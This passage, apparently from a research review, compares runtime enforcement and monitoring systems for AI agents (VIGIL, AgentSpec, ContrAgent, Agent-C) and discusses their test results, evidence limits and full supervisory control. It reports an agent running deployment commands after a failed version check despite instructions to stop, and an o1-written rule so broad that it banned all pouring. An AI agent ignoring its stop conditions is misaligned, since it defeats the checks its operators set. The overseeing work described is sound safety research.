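The researchers then applied VIGIL to 216 runs with skills published by companies and open-source projects, replacing outside tools with harmless stand-ins. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, of which the researchers confirmed 34. In one case, Databricks' instructions told the agent to stop if its command-line tool was missing or too old. The agent ran deployment commands even though the version check did not return the expected result. The study doesn't report how many violations VIGIL missed in these runs.

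AgentSpec did much better in its developers' own tests. Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and their rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run. The rules flagged 91% of the programs outside two categories in which none of the agent's programs contained the flaw in question. Reviewers judged about one in six of the flagged programs to be harmless.

AgentSpec's rules also stopped a simulated household robot from carrying out any hazardous task, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. In all eight driving scenarios, the rules kept a self-driving car from breaking traffic laws. But the researchers wrote the coding rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks and took the driving rules from the work that supplied the scenarios.

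The results were weaker when OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad. A rule meant to prevent damage from spilled liquids banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

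### Limits of the evidence

Most of the agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may follow written rules more reliably, which would reduce the advantage of enforcement over prompting. An enforcement system handles a given call the same way whether the model is old or new, but a more capable agent may find actions that the rules do not cover.

Several of the main results, including VIGIL's comparison and ContrAgent's prompt-injection test, come from recorded runs. Records of an unsupervised agent cannot show how it would respond to a refusal. When ContrAgent blocked a call in a replay, the researchers counted the attack as stopped and the task as failed, but either outcome could have been different in a live run.

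The main tests of ContrAgent and Agent-C take their rules from the same policies that define correct behaviour in the benchmark. This tests enforcement fairly, but it leaves out much of the work in a real organization, where someone has to find the relevant rules, resolve ambiguities and notice what is missing.

Each system's developers also ran its tests. Two of ContrAgent's three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, which publishes the open-source software that ContrAgent was originally derived from. The choice of test can greatly affect the results. AgentSpec stopped every household hazard in its developers' experiment but found fewer than half of the violations in Li and colleagues' comparison.

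### What full supervision would add

All four systems can reject a refund that breaks the rule. A full supervisor must also reject a harmless action if an uncontrollable event could then break the rule.

Suppose the agent can accept a return with the `acceptReturn` tool. When the parcel arrives, a payment service automatically refunds the customer, and neither the agent nor the supervisor can stop the refund. The rule still requires a manager to approve the refund first.

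| Approval for order 18 | Proposed call | Check for existing violations | Full supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| not yet | `acceptReturn(18)` | allows | blocks |
| granted | `acceptReturn(18)` | allows | allows |

Accepting the return breaks no rule, so ContrAgent allows it even without an approval. Agent-C also allows it, because it requires only one compliant continuation, and the manager might still approve the refund before the parcel arrives. If the parcel arrives first, the payment service breaks the rule by issuing the refund without approval. ContrAgent could hide the service's report from the agent but could not reverse the refund. A full supervisor accounts for every order in which the approval and the parcel might arrive, so it makes the agent wait for the approval before accepting the return.

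Agent-C's check also gives less assurance that the agent can finish. If a confirmation must follow every refund, Agent-C allows a refund even when the agent has no working tool for sending the confirmation. As explained earlier, a supervisor that knows the agent's program can block that refund.

Gu and Zhu likewise note that AgentSpec and similar systems enforce the rules they receive, but do not compute a supervisor that stays safe whatever tools output or humans decide. A designer who notices the problem with returns can add the rule "no accepted return before approval", which any of the four systems could enforce. Computing a full supervisor would find such rules automatically, but only if the designer's model includes the automatic refund.
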